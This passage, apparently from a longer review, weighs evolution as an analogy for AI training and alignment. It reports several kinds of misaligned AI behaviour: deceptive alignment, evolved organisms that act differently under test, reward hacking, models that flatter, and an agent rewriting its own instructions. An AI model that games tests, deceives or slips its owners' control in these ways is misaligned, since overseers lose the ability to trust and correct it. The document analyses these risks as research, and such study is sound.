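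A supercomputer that does 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about three million billion years to perform the computation that Cotra estimates evolution used. Tierra's longest early runs executed fewer than three billion instructions, far too few for a fair comparison between their output and the biosphere's. Cotra's estimate covers only brains, and including the simulation of bodies and surroundings could make it much higher. But engineers could skip many of evolution's wasteful steps, and Cotra gave the estimate only a 10% weight in her forecast of when transformative AI would arrive.

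Some participants at York thought artificial worlds should count as unbounded until someone finds a reason they aren't, since they might just need more time and space. Bedau and colleagues disagree, having found that adding resources to their worlds made no significant difference to the pattern. Ray also disagrees, writing that scaling up the original Tierra "would certainly not" have got it out of stasis. They could be right, since a patch in Bugs has nine squares however long the world runs. But no one has tested this by running any of these worlds at anything like the scale of Cotra's estimate.

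The physical world may also be a much richer place to evolve in than a simulated one. Taylor argues that the usual Darwinian ingredients, such as variation and competition, account only for exploratory open-endedness, and that the other kinds depend on the building blocks of organisms and the laws of their environment. Feathers could help birds fly because air has properties that no one had to program. A Tierran program can find new uses for an instruction only within the rules of its virtual computer.

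A rich environment is not enough by itself either. Steen Rasmussen, who designs protocells (minimal artificial cells), reported at York that in simulations his design could evolve only a faster metabolism. A richer environment would give it more to do, but he warned that adding chemicals without a plan tends to produce "black tar".

Bedau and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that organisms create opportunities for each other, as trees did for giraffes. Evita and Bugs excluded such relationships by design, so their failure fits this explanation. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016) gives some support from much simpler systems, grids of cells that change according to rules. The paper calls a system open-ended if it runs without repeating itself for longer than an isolated system could, and does things that no isolated system does.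 Letting the rules change with the state of the grid produced open-ended systems more often than the other methods tried, and was the only method that kept working in larger grids.

Tierra is a problem for this third explanation, because its evolution stopped even though its parasites and hosts shaped each other's evolution. The explanations most plausibly depend on each other. Organisms can create new niches only if their world contains enough to make them from, and finding those niches takes many trials. Nobody has varied scale, chemistry and interaction separately in one system and measured transformational novelty, so how much each contributes is a matter of judgment.

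### What one success can show

The comparison between life and Tierra also requires care because Ray could watch Tierra fail, but nobody could have watched life on Earth fail to produce observers. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* mentions this difference in passing and suggests that it deserves study.

Bostrom described this effect for the record of evolution, and in 2012 he and Carl Shulman worked out its consequences for AI. The fact that blind evolution produced human intelligence does not show that intelligence is easy to produce. Suppose there are 10²² planets on which life could start. If one in ten produces intelligent beings, 10²¹ planets have inhabitants who can wonder how hard intelligence is to produce. If only one in 10¹⁵ does, ten million planets have such inhabitants. In both cases, all of them see that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, so seeing this does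 not help them decide which case is true.

The same reasoning applies to the computation estimate. Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations cover one run of evolution, which we know succeeded. If only one such run in a thousand produces intelligence, an engineer who repeated the process should expect to need about 10⁴⁴ operations.

Some philosophers reject this reasoning and hold that we should favour hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. On their view, our existence is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom show that the strength of the evolutionary argument depends on which approach is right.

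They also look for evidence that this effect distorts less. Observers will always find that their own ancestors evolved intelligence, but they won't necessarily find clever animals on other branches of the tree of life. Octopuses solve problems and crows make tools, and the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was probably a small wormlike animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. Considerable intelligence has therefore evolved more than once, which suggests that evolving it from a simple nervous system isn't extremely unlikely. But octopuses and humans inherited nerve cells, and everything that evolved before them, from the same ancestors. Those earlier steps may have happened only once, and octopuses haven't evolved human-level intelligence.

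## Whether training an AI resembles evolution

The record of evolution is relevant to AI only if some part of AI development works the way evolution did. Writers who rely on the comparison agree that an adult human corresponds to a trained AI system, but they disagree about what corresponds to natural selection.

### Two ways to match the parts

Hubinger and colleagues compare gradient descent to natural selection. Both processes make many small adjustments according to a score, and both can produce something that pursues its own goals. Soares relies on the same comparison when he expects AI systems to depart from their training goals as humans departed from fitness.

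Steven Byrnes proposes a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human breadth of ability). He compares the genome to the code that engineers write to train a program, such as one that plays Pac-Man. A person's learning from birth corresponds to running that code, and evolution corresponds to the engineers. Quintin Pope makes the same comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

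| In biology | If selection is like gradient descent | If selection is like engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers who design the learning program |
| Genome | The weights, which also stand for the brain | The program's code, including what it rewards |
| Learning during a lifetime | What the finished model works out while in use | Training by gradient descent |
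| Adult | The trained model | The trained model |

A question on the forum LessWrong, *natural selection vs gradient descent*, gives the main reason for comparing training to learning within a lifetime rather than to evolution. Selection shaped the brain's layout, its starting connections and the rules by which experience changes them, whereas gradient descent is itself such a rule. Which comparison fits better therefore depends on how much of an adult's mind comes from learning. Newborn babies already like sugar, which fits the comparison with evolution, but the wish to build cathedrals is not present at birth.

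Byrnes says that the evolution analogy applies to an AI only if an automated search finds the AI, the search does most of the design work, and the finished system can think without the search still running. The human brain meets all three conditions. For example, people can work out answers to hard questions without further evolution. Byrnes expects human-level AI to fail at least one of the conditions.

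One of his reasons is that engineers who copy nature rarely copy evolution. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not breed generations of flying machines. He also points out that people wrote every well-known learning algorithm by hand. Automated search works well for programs that need little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. It suits learning algorithms less well, because a single run can take weeks on a supercomputer and the principles behind them are fairly simple.

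Language models only partly fit this picture. Engineers wrote the learning algorithm, but gradient descent determined how the finished model processes a question, and companies usually keep the weights fixed while people use it. Byrnes granted that such a model learns a little within a conversation, but doubted that this would be enough for human-level AI. His preferred comparison therefore depends partly on a prediction about how human-level AI will learn.

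Clune's AI-generating algorithm would meet Byrnes's conditions almost exactly, because its search would discover learning methods as well as networks. Hand-written learning algorithms will beat Clune's approach if Byrnes is right about efficiency, but if Clune is right, the alignment writers' comparison with evolution will fit his systems better than it fits today's.

Byrnes doesn't know which of the two routes would make safe AI easier to build, and he expects very difficult inner misalignment problems on both. People also depart from what their own learning process rewards. Someone who has never taken heroin can know that it would intensely stimulate the brain's reward system and still refuse it for their children's sake. On the second match, this refusal is an example of inner misalignment, even though most people would consider it sensible.

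### Separate training runs

Pope thinks the contrast between ancestral and modern humans is the wrong kind of example for showing that a trained system can change its behaviour when conditions change. Each person starts learning afresh in the world they are born into, whereas alignment writers treat ancestral life as training and modern life as the period of use that follows. In Pope's terms, the contrast is between one copy of a system trained in environment A and a new copy trained in environment B. It is much less surprising for those two copies to behave differently than for a single trained system to change its behaviour.

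The objection is strong for acquired tastes and weaker for drives that genes build in, which are the same in both copies. Some changes also happened within a single lifetime. The first women to take the contraceptive pill, in the 1960s, had grown up without it and did not need a new upbringing to want it.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that the idea of separate runs is not reassuring even if it is correct. If everything depends on the learner's own training, the outcome depends on the details of its data and conditions, which laboratories will keep changing as the systems become more capable.

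Pope also disputes the sharp left turn. He attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture, which let people pass on what they learned. In most species, whatever an animal learns is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. Even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture gathers information roughly 100,000 times as fast as selection. AI developers already keep what their models learn, because they spend most of their computing power on one large training run rather than on millions of short-lived learners.

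Pope concludes that evolution provides no evidence about sudden jumps in AI. He allows that AI could still improve very quickly by doing AI research or by seeking out its own training data, though he expects either process to be more gradual and easier to test. The reply argues that these two routes are much like what humans did when they worked out how to teach each other. It also argues that evolution must provide some evidence. If human abilities had grown slowly and people had consciously pursued fitness, that would have reassured everyone, so the actual record must be some evidence in the other direction.

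This is correct, but it does not settle how much evidence the record provides. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI training tends to produce misaligned goals. She thinks humans would have departed from fitness with 99% probability if it does, and with 90% probability if it does not, because of features peculiar to evolution. The human case then raises her estimate from 50% to only about 52%. Most of the dispute is over the 90% figure.

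### One result per life, or one adjustment per weight

The Price equation makes the resemblance between selection and gradient descent more exact. Suppose that each extra unit of a trait z brings β more offspring. The covariance between offspring and trait is then β times the variance of the trait, and the selection part of the equation becomes

Δz̄ = (Var(z)/w̄) × β

Natural selection and gradient descent both multiply a slope by a step size. Selection moves a trait's average up a slope of fitness, and its step size is the trait's variance divided by the average number of offspring. If beak depth has a variance of 1 mm², birds average two offspring and each extra millimetre brings 0.2 more, selection moves the average depth by (1/2) × 0.2 = 0.1 mm. Gradient descent instead moves down a slope of error. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman argues on such grounds that,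 with a handful of assumptions, evolution approaches gradient descent in the limit. On his account, a computer that calculates the slope directly does the same job far more efficiently.

Gradient descent is much more efficient than evolution because it calculates a separate adjustment for every weight. Evolution tries random variants, and each organism's life provides a single result, its number of offspring, for all its genes together. Selection that lets one animal in four reproduce provides about two bits of information, though sexual reproduction can raise this limit. In a network with n weights, a small random change typically achieves only about 1/√n as much as the best change of the same size. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, that is less than one part in 600,000.

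*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* presents the precision of gradient descent as a reason for hope. A breeder who wants dogs that never bite strangers has to wait for suitable variants to turn up, whereas gradient descent can change whatever produced the bad behaviour each time it occurs. But the same precision makes gradient descent better at fitting a flawed measure, so an engineer who rewards flattery by mistake will quickly get a model that flatters.

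### The genome bottleneck

Selection can change a brain only by changing the genome, which is too small to list the brain's connections. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and takes two bits to record, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes. A human brain has something like 10¹⁴ connections between nerve cells, and a list with even one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times what the genome can hold. The genes instead set out a general plan, rules for learning and some built-in rewards, and experience determines the rest. By contrast, gradient descent sets all the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

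Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this difference central to their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. The three co-founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer. They compare selection to a program that trains another program. They argue that the final behaviour is hard to predict from the outer program's objective, but that this is weak evidence about a network that engineers train directly. They think human learning is the closer parallel, because it too works on the connections that produce behaviour. They write that "You do get what you train for" in the sense that a child who grows up where everyone regards lending at interest as immoral will almost certainly come to agree.

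The example of raising a child depends on the child's nature as well as the upbringing. Evolution equipped children to absorb the morals of the people around them, while chimpanzees raised in human homes still develop as chimpanzees. Reliably teaching values to humans therefore shows that some learners take on the values in their training data, but it does not show whether neural networks do.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* uses the bottleneck for a more limited argument. Selection never adjusted an individual brain. It would have had to find a genome that makes adults care about one abstract goal in any environment, and there may be no such genome of a reasonable size. Evolution's failure to find one is a reason to expect failure from an engineer who picks a network's layout and a few settings and then hopes for good values, but nobody proposes to build an AI that way. It is only weak evidence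 about an engineer who can adjust every weight.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that our ancestors did better if they seemed like good friends. Genes could not encode every situation in which lying is safe, so the simpler way to make people seem friendly and honest was to make them genuinely so. Gradient descent can store a vast number of patterns for seeming friendly in particular conversations, so a general motive behind them is less necessary.

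The two conclusions are compatible, because Barnett and colleagues describe how closely training can fit the behaviour that engineers measure, while Yudkowsky and Soares describe how the network behaves where nobody measured. But a small genome cannot be the main cause of human honesty, because lions also have small genomes and, as Yudkowsky and Soares mention, routinely kill the cubs of others. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that gradient descent has some preference for simple solutions, though a weaker one than selection has. Researchers can measure how much weaker it is by studying networks, without any help from biology.

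### Whether there was a concept to aim at

Selection also needs variation. Before anyone had the idea of genetic fitness, nobody cared about it more than anyone else did, so the variance in the equation was zero, and so was the change, however strong the pressure. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted that machine learning differs here, since a model can learn what its makers want from its data. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* illustrates this with current systems. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's language model, can give an excellent definition of inclusive fitness and a good list of what people would want in an improved dog, while no dog's genome contains anything of the sort.

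A model can have a concept without caring about it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a system can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. They think a model can likewise predict and imitate friendly people without being friendly.

Ancestral humans also had concepts much closer to fitness than sweetness is. They knew what grandchildren were, and could have evolved to plan their lives around having as many as possible. Selection did produce people who love their grandchildren, but few made such plans. One possible reason is that long-range planning takes too much thought, which could apply to AI as well. Another is that no small set of genes strengthens one particular wish without changing anything else. This second reason applies less to AI, because gradient descent directly changes the weights that store the concept.

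The essay on selective breeding argues that training can connect a concept to behaviour. It cites models that recognise when a distressed user has an irrational belief and gently steer the user away from it. The most common failure is to agree with the delusion. The essay attributes this failure to training that rewarded flattery, an explanation that Soares conceded was possible.

### Testing and retraining

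Engineers, unlike natural selection, can test a system and retrain it. Barnett and colleagues compare this to how cars and aircraft became safer over many versions. They say that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it, without a grand solution to alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works only while an AI is too weak to resist correction. After that, alignment has to work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line. They write that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and that AI systems will likewise pass through a long middle stage in which people can spot problems and adjust.

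The comparison with Microsoft leaves out that the company's employees can resign, refuse an order or talk to a regulator. Thousands of copies of one AI might all have the same fault and no inclination to report it. A long middle stage helps only if faults show up during it. According to the reply to Pope, experiments on weaker systems predict the behaviour of stronger ones only if nothing important changes in between, which is what the two sides disagree about. Iteration is an advantage over natural selection, but only against faults that people can see.

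### Scores for behaviour and motives that fit them

Gradient descent and selection share a limitation that neither precision nor testing removes by itself. Both act on what a system does. Hubinger and colleagues' maze, in which every door in training is red, shows this in a network with just two weights. Let the network rate an object by

rating = w₁ × door + w₂ × red

where "door" is 1 for a door and 0 for anything else, and "red" is 1 for red things. The right rating for a red door is 6. In training, every object is a red door, so the error is (w₁ + w₂ − 6)², and its slope is the same for both weights. If both start at 0, gradient descent raises them together until each is 3. The error is then zero and training stops. Outside the maze, the network rates a red apple at 3 and a blue door at 3. If the weights had started at 1 and 5, the error would have been zero from the beginning and nothing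 would have changed, although this network cares mostly about redness.

Adjusting every weight did not help here, because no adjustment would have improved the measured behaviour. The starting weights and the training rule determine that the first network will split its interest equally, whereas chance could decide whether the foragers seek sweetness or energy. Adding one blue door to the training data, also with a right rating of 6, would move w₁ to 6 and w₂ to 0, but engineers can only add it if they think of it.

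Barnett and colleagues object that this kind of reasoning can undermine confidence in anyone. A coworker who brings home-made biscuits to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, and the biscuits fit both explanations. Without a specific reason for suspicion, the second is implausible. But people trust the coworker partly because they know a lot about humans, very few of whom poison their offices. They know less about a new kind of mind, though they learn more from every system they use and study.

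### Selective breeding

In selective breeding, as in AI training, someone chooses the target, which is not true of natural selection or human learning. The essay on selective breeding argues that breeders, like engineers, decide the learner's environment and rewards. People cannot choose their brain's built-in rewards, some of which encourage cruelty or cheating. On this view, dogs should be judged by whether they became what breeders wanted. Faulting them for not maximising their fitness is as odd as saying that Sotala's moth breeder was breeding for fitness.

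Breeding mostly succeeded in making dogs friendly to people. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and less of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing human faces raises their level of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The essay adds, however, that superintelligent dogs might love their owners and still replace humanity with creatures that are better at throwing sticks and giving affection. Breeders selected dogs for being good company, which is different from selecting them for wanting what is good for people.

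Dogs became tame over thousands of years, and nobody recorded the process. To observe it in foxes, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. He and his colleague Lyudmila Trut chose parents only by how they behaved towards people. Every month until a young fox was about seven months old, an experimenter offered it food by hand and tried to stroke it. About one male in 20 and one female in five were bred. The staff did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people short, so that any change would be inherited rather than learned.

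By the sixth generation, some fox pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. Trut reported in 1999 that such pups made up 18% of the tenth generation, 35% of the twentieth and 70 to 80% after 40 years. Some foxes also had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, which nobody had selected for.

The result is relevant to the worry that selecting for behaviour cannot shape motives. The staff selected foxes by their scores on a short test, and the foxes they bred also sought out people at other times. The simplest way for genes to produce a fox that passes the test may be to produce one that likes people, much as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest for human friendship.

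The experiment is limited evidence even about foxes. Fur farmers had already kept Belyaev's line for decades, and in 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced it to farms in eastern Canada where foxes with white patches were known long before the experiment. The early farmers had probably already produced some of the changes seen in his foxes. The foxes also spent their lives in cages much like the ones they were tested in, so nobody learned how they would act with real power over people.

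For AI, the most serious limit of the comparison is that a fox could not pretend to be friendly because it had worked out that friendly foxes get to breed. Hubinger and colleagues describe an AI system that could do the equivalent. It would understand its training objective and pursue it in order to get through training, while keeping a different goal. They call this deceptive alignment, which is unrelated to the deceptive objectives of evolutionary computation. Breeding offers no precedent to suggest whether deceptive alignment would happen.

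### Competition between companies as natural selection

Even if training an AI resembles breeding, developers compete with one another. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans* that AI development as a whole already meets Lewontin's three conditions, because AI systems differ, new versions inherit much from old ones, and successful systems stay on the market while the rest disappear. He expects competing companies and militaries to hand over more and more decisions to whichever agents work best, and he expects those agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and have few moral constraints. This selection would act on AI systems however well any single training run went.

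The philosopher Maarten Boudry and his colleague Simon Friederich answered him in a peer-reviewed paper. In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter essay on it, Boudry (2025) accepts that AI development meets the three conditions but denies that they lead to selfishness. They require only that some variants leave more copies than others, for whatever reason. Dogs meet the conditions too, and some dogs left more descendants because people liked them. Breeders have killed dogs that bit people, or not let them breed, so most dogs are now meek and friendly. Selection produces selfishness when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

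Biologists call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are somewhere in between, since most choose their own mates. Boudry writes that AI systems are thoroughly domesticated by this test, because people decide which models to build and release, and GPT-4 does not produce GPT-5 by itself. He grants that domestication can be shallow, since dogs still sometimes bite and cattle still struggle at the slaughterhouse after thousands of years of breeding.

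The reply to Hendrycks's point about competition is that customers decide what competition rewards. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous. Pan Am went bankrupt after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed its poor security. Rival states also have no use for weapons that attack their owners.

Boudry's answer works best for faults that customers notice and dislike. A plane crash is hard to miss, but a user may never discover that an assistant has misled them, and many users enjoy flattery. When customers reward a system for pleasing them, the selection is not blind, but it can still favour a trait that harms them. Domestication prevents Hendrycks's outcome only if the people selecting systems can tell a trustworthy one from one that only seems trustworthy.

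Control over reproduction is a useful test because it can change. An agent that rewrites its own instructions, as in the OpenClaw case, has taken over a small part of what its owner used to decide. Boudry agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems competing and reproducing without human control could evolve a lust for dominance. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined a version of this, a walled park in which millions of robots fight over a factory and the winners build more of themselves. Boudry sees no sign of anyone heading toward such a scenario. Friederich ended the project less worried about evolution making AI selfish, but still worried about other dangers. Their disagreement with Hendrycks is mainly about how much control people will give up, which the theory of natural selection cannot predict.

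### Evidence from AI systems themselves

Many of these writers would rather look at AI directly than compare it with evolution. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, which is a sensible starting point for guessing about the next war. Nobody would use it to estimate the casualties of the war in Ukraine, because almost any report from that war is better evidence. The essay argues that direct observations of AI systems are likewise better evidence than the comparison with evolution. It also notes that many people wrongly expected the first program that could hold a conversation to have obvious goals of its own, because intelligence and the pursuit of goals always go together in animals.

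Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable, because it is consistent with today's systems being friendly and its distinctive prediction is only about superintelligent ones. Barnett and colleagues also think the bad behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail in staged tests and cheating on programming tasks, looks human rather than alien. One commenter under the essay thinks this hardly matters, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. Another argues that some risks will appear only in very capable systems, and that reasoning about them can still be sound before then.

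That last defence is fair, but it means the conclusion depends on the reasoning. The claim that training often leaves goals undetermined applies to networks of any size, so researchers can check it now. The conditions under which it holds matter more than whether humans are a good example of it.

The comparison with wars is also less one-sided than the essay suggests. Today's systems are like a war in progress, so direct evidence about them should count for far more than any analogy. The superintelligent systems that Yudkowsky and Soares fear are like the next war, and people need a record of similar cases to reason about them. Language models trained by gradient descent are a closer match than early humans are. But humans remain the only case in which a new kind of mind took control of its surroundings, and experiments on systems under their makers' control cannot replace that evidence.

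## What evolution-like systems built by engineers have done

Engineers have run processes much like evolution on computers for decades. These are better evidence than natural evolution in one respect, because a person wrote the measure that decides which variants continue and can say what they meant by it. When a program does well on the measure but fails to do what that person intended, there is no need to argue about whether there was an objective to miss.

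### Solutions that surprised their designers

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. It includes some of the best-known examples of badly chosen objectives, although Lehman and his co-author Stanley are leading advocates of search without objectives. The team chose the stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often.

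In 1994, the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds and hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement. At first the creatures evolved to be tall and stiff and to fall over, because a tall body picks up speed as it falls. Some added a somersault to keep going. Sims dealt with this by letting every creature settle before the measurement began.

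GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, scored each candidate by how many tests it passed. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes put numbers in the wrong order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates and wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

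Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. The organisms began to perform replication-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test, and could still benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent.

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to be able to walk after damage. Their program searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how much time each foot spent on the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the program found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

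Lehman and colleagues classify the elbow walk as a legitimate solution and the other three as failures to specify the measure properly. They define creativity as producing something both original and effective. All four results were effective by the measures used, so the difference lies in what the researchers wanted. Cully's group wanted any gait that kept the feet up. Sims wanted more than speed, but his score left out the rest. The falling tower might have been a good solution for someone who wanted to cross a ditch quickly.

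An open-endedness researcher may see in these stories solutions that no person had thought of, including one that experts believed impossible. An alignment writer may see the same stories as examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in a way its designer did not intend. Nature offers no clear example of reward hacking, because natural selection has no designer whose intentions an organism could violate.

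The stories are weaker evidence for the kind of misalignment that the taste for sugar illustrates. Sims's creatures did exactly what his score rewarded, under the conditions in which he scored them. They had no learned goal that later diverged from that score. They resemble chatbots that flatter users because their training rewarded flattery.

Ofria's organisms come closer to what alignment writers fear. Hubinger and colleagues describe a deceptively aligned system that would behave well in training because it understood that it was in training. The organisms understood nothing, but selection alone made them behave one way in the test and another way elsewhere. A good test result can therefore be misleading even when the system is not planning to deceive anyone.

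Digital evolution also gave an early test of the argument about stepping stones. In the artificial world Avida, Lenski, Ofria and others rewarded organisms for performing logical functions, the hardest of which was to tell whether two 32-bit numbers were equal. This function evolved in about half of the populations. Several of the paths to it included harmful mutations, two of which halved fitness. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded these mutations. In a separate set of 50 populations, the researchers rewarded only the hardest function, and none evolved it. This supports Lehman and Stanley's claim that a distant goal is a poor guide, though the populations that succeeded also had objectives, since they were rewarded for the easier functions.

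### Obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes the obstacle-course program that Clune helped to write. The program extends minimal criterion coevolution, in which mazes and robots evolve together. In that method, robots are not selected for getting better at a maze they have already solved, but POET keeps training every robot on its own course.

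Each course is a strip of ground for a simulated two-legged walker. It has five kinds of feature that can change: the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height of steps, the number of steps and the roughness of the surface. The program starts with flat ground and one untrained neural network, then repeats three operations:

1. It makes altered copies of existing courses. A course can have copies only if its walker scores at least 200 on it, and the program keeps a copy only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that it is neither hopeless nor trivial. The more unusual copies have priority.
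2. It trains each walker to score higher on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces the resident if a visitor does better.

At most 20 courses are active at once, and the oldest are removed to make room for new ones. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

They then tested whether ordinary training could solve the courses that POET had produced and solved. They trained new walkers directly on three of these courses, with wide gaps, rugged ground and high stumps, running the training five times on each course. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to move forward and then freeze in front of the first serious obstacle.

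The scoring rules explain why. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling. Suppose that it has 18 points when it reaches a wide gap, that a successful jump would let it finish with 230, and that a failed jump ends the attempt at 18 − 100 = −82. If it succeeds one time in ten, jumping earns 0.1 × 230 + 0.9 × (−82) = −51 on average, while standing still keeps the 18 points. Jumping has the higher average only once it succeeds about a third of the time. Until then, a walker that practises jumping scores lower than one that stands still. This is deception in Lehman and Stanley's sense, though the score was an ordinary one that nobody had designed to mislead.

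A fairer comparison for POET is training on a series of increasingly difficult courses. Wang and colleagues built such a series for each course in a sample of POET's, starting with flat ground and raising the obstacles step by step towards the target course. The training used the same amount of computation as POET had. It often solved courses in the easiest of the three difficulty classes, but consistently fell short on the harder two.

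Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the exchange of walkers. In each of three runs, the program tried about 19,000 times to replace a resident walker, and about half of the attempts succeeded. When the researchers switched the exchange off, POET solved no courses in the hardest class.

In one case, a walker had learned to shuffle across flat ground without standing up. The program put a copy of it on a course with small stumps, where shuffling made it stumble, and over several hundred rounds of training the copy learned to stand and jump. The program then moved the copy back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The original shuffler reached only 309 with the same amount of training. A person designing training for flat ground would be unlikely to include stumps.

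The comparison favours POET in one way, because the targets were courses POET had already solved. Wang and colleagues concede that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. A different test could have had someone else pick 20 hard courses and counted how many each method solved. The result still shows that a roundabout route can easily reach some things that a direct route cannot.

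Every walker in POET trains on a score, and only the choice of courses is open-ended. POET therefore supports the conclusion that pursuing many local objectives, and moving walkers between them, can beat pursuing a single distant one, but not that search should abandon objectives. Life on Earth might work like that too, but biologists can't rerun evolution without such transfers to check.

POET uses eight numbers to set the obstacles on a course, and each number has a maximum, so the program would eventually run out of new kinds of course. According to *Enhanced POET* (2020), the original program also had trouble balancing creativity with optimization.

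### A coding agent that rewrites itself

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing. The paper describes a coding agent from Sakana AI, which Clune also worked on. The agent changes its own code, is tested, and keeps the new version if it still functions.

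The agent is a program wrapped around a language model. The program sets which tools the model has and how the model approaches a task, but the model never changes. At each step, the system picks a parent from an archive of all earlier working agents. Another model reads the logs of tasks that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into a copy of its code. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

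The system gives each possible parent a weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of test tasks that the agent solves and n is the number of working copies it has already produced. The first factor is larger for agents that solve more tasks, and the second is larger for agents with fewer working copies. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working copies gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves 40% and has none gets about 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to choose it. An agent that solves 20% still has a small chance of being chosen.

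Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 steps on each of two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. SWE-bench contains real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. The starting agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best later agent solved 50.0%, about as many as the best open-source agent designed by people and checked by the benchmark's maintainers. On the full Polyglot set, the starting agent solved 14.2% and the best later agent 30.7%.

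Many of the improvements were sensible engineering. The first agent had to replace a whole file to edit it, while later agents could change a few lines. Later agents also learned to attempt a task several times and pick the best answer. Small differences in implementation had large effects. Two agents received similar suggestions for finer editing, but one solved 23.3% of tasks and the other solved 40.5% and became the ancestor of many later improvements. Two agents in the line that led to the best one scored lower than their parents.

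Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The Polyglot figures here come from the 50 tasks that they used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent does all the rewriting | 39.0% | 28.0% |
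| No archive: always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive made hardly any progress, but this is weak evidence about the effect of following an objective, because that version always built on its latest agent and so kept bad changes as well as good ones. The version that always picked the best agent is closer to a search that follows an objective. It gained about 20 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so building on weaker agents helped, but following the score achieved about two thirds as much. Self-improvement also helped, but a version in which the unchanged starting agent did all the rewriting was almost as good as the one that always picked the best agent.

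The sizes of these differences are uncertain. On Polyglot, the gap between 38% and 30% is four tasks out of 50. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full system also used more resources. A single SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while each of two comparison runs without a key component cost about $10,000.

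The gains partly carried over when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer language model, replaced the one used during the search. The best SWE-bench agent then solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The best Polyglot agent solved 36.8% of tasks, compared with 35.6% for the starting agent. Some of what the Polyglot search found seems to have helped only the weaker model used in that search.

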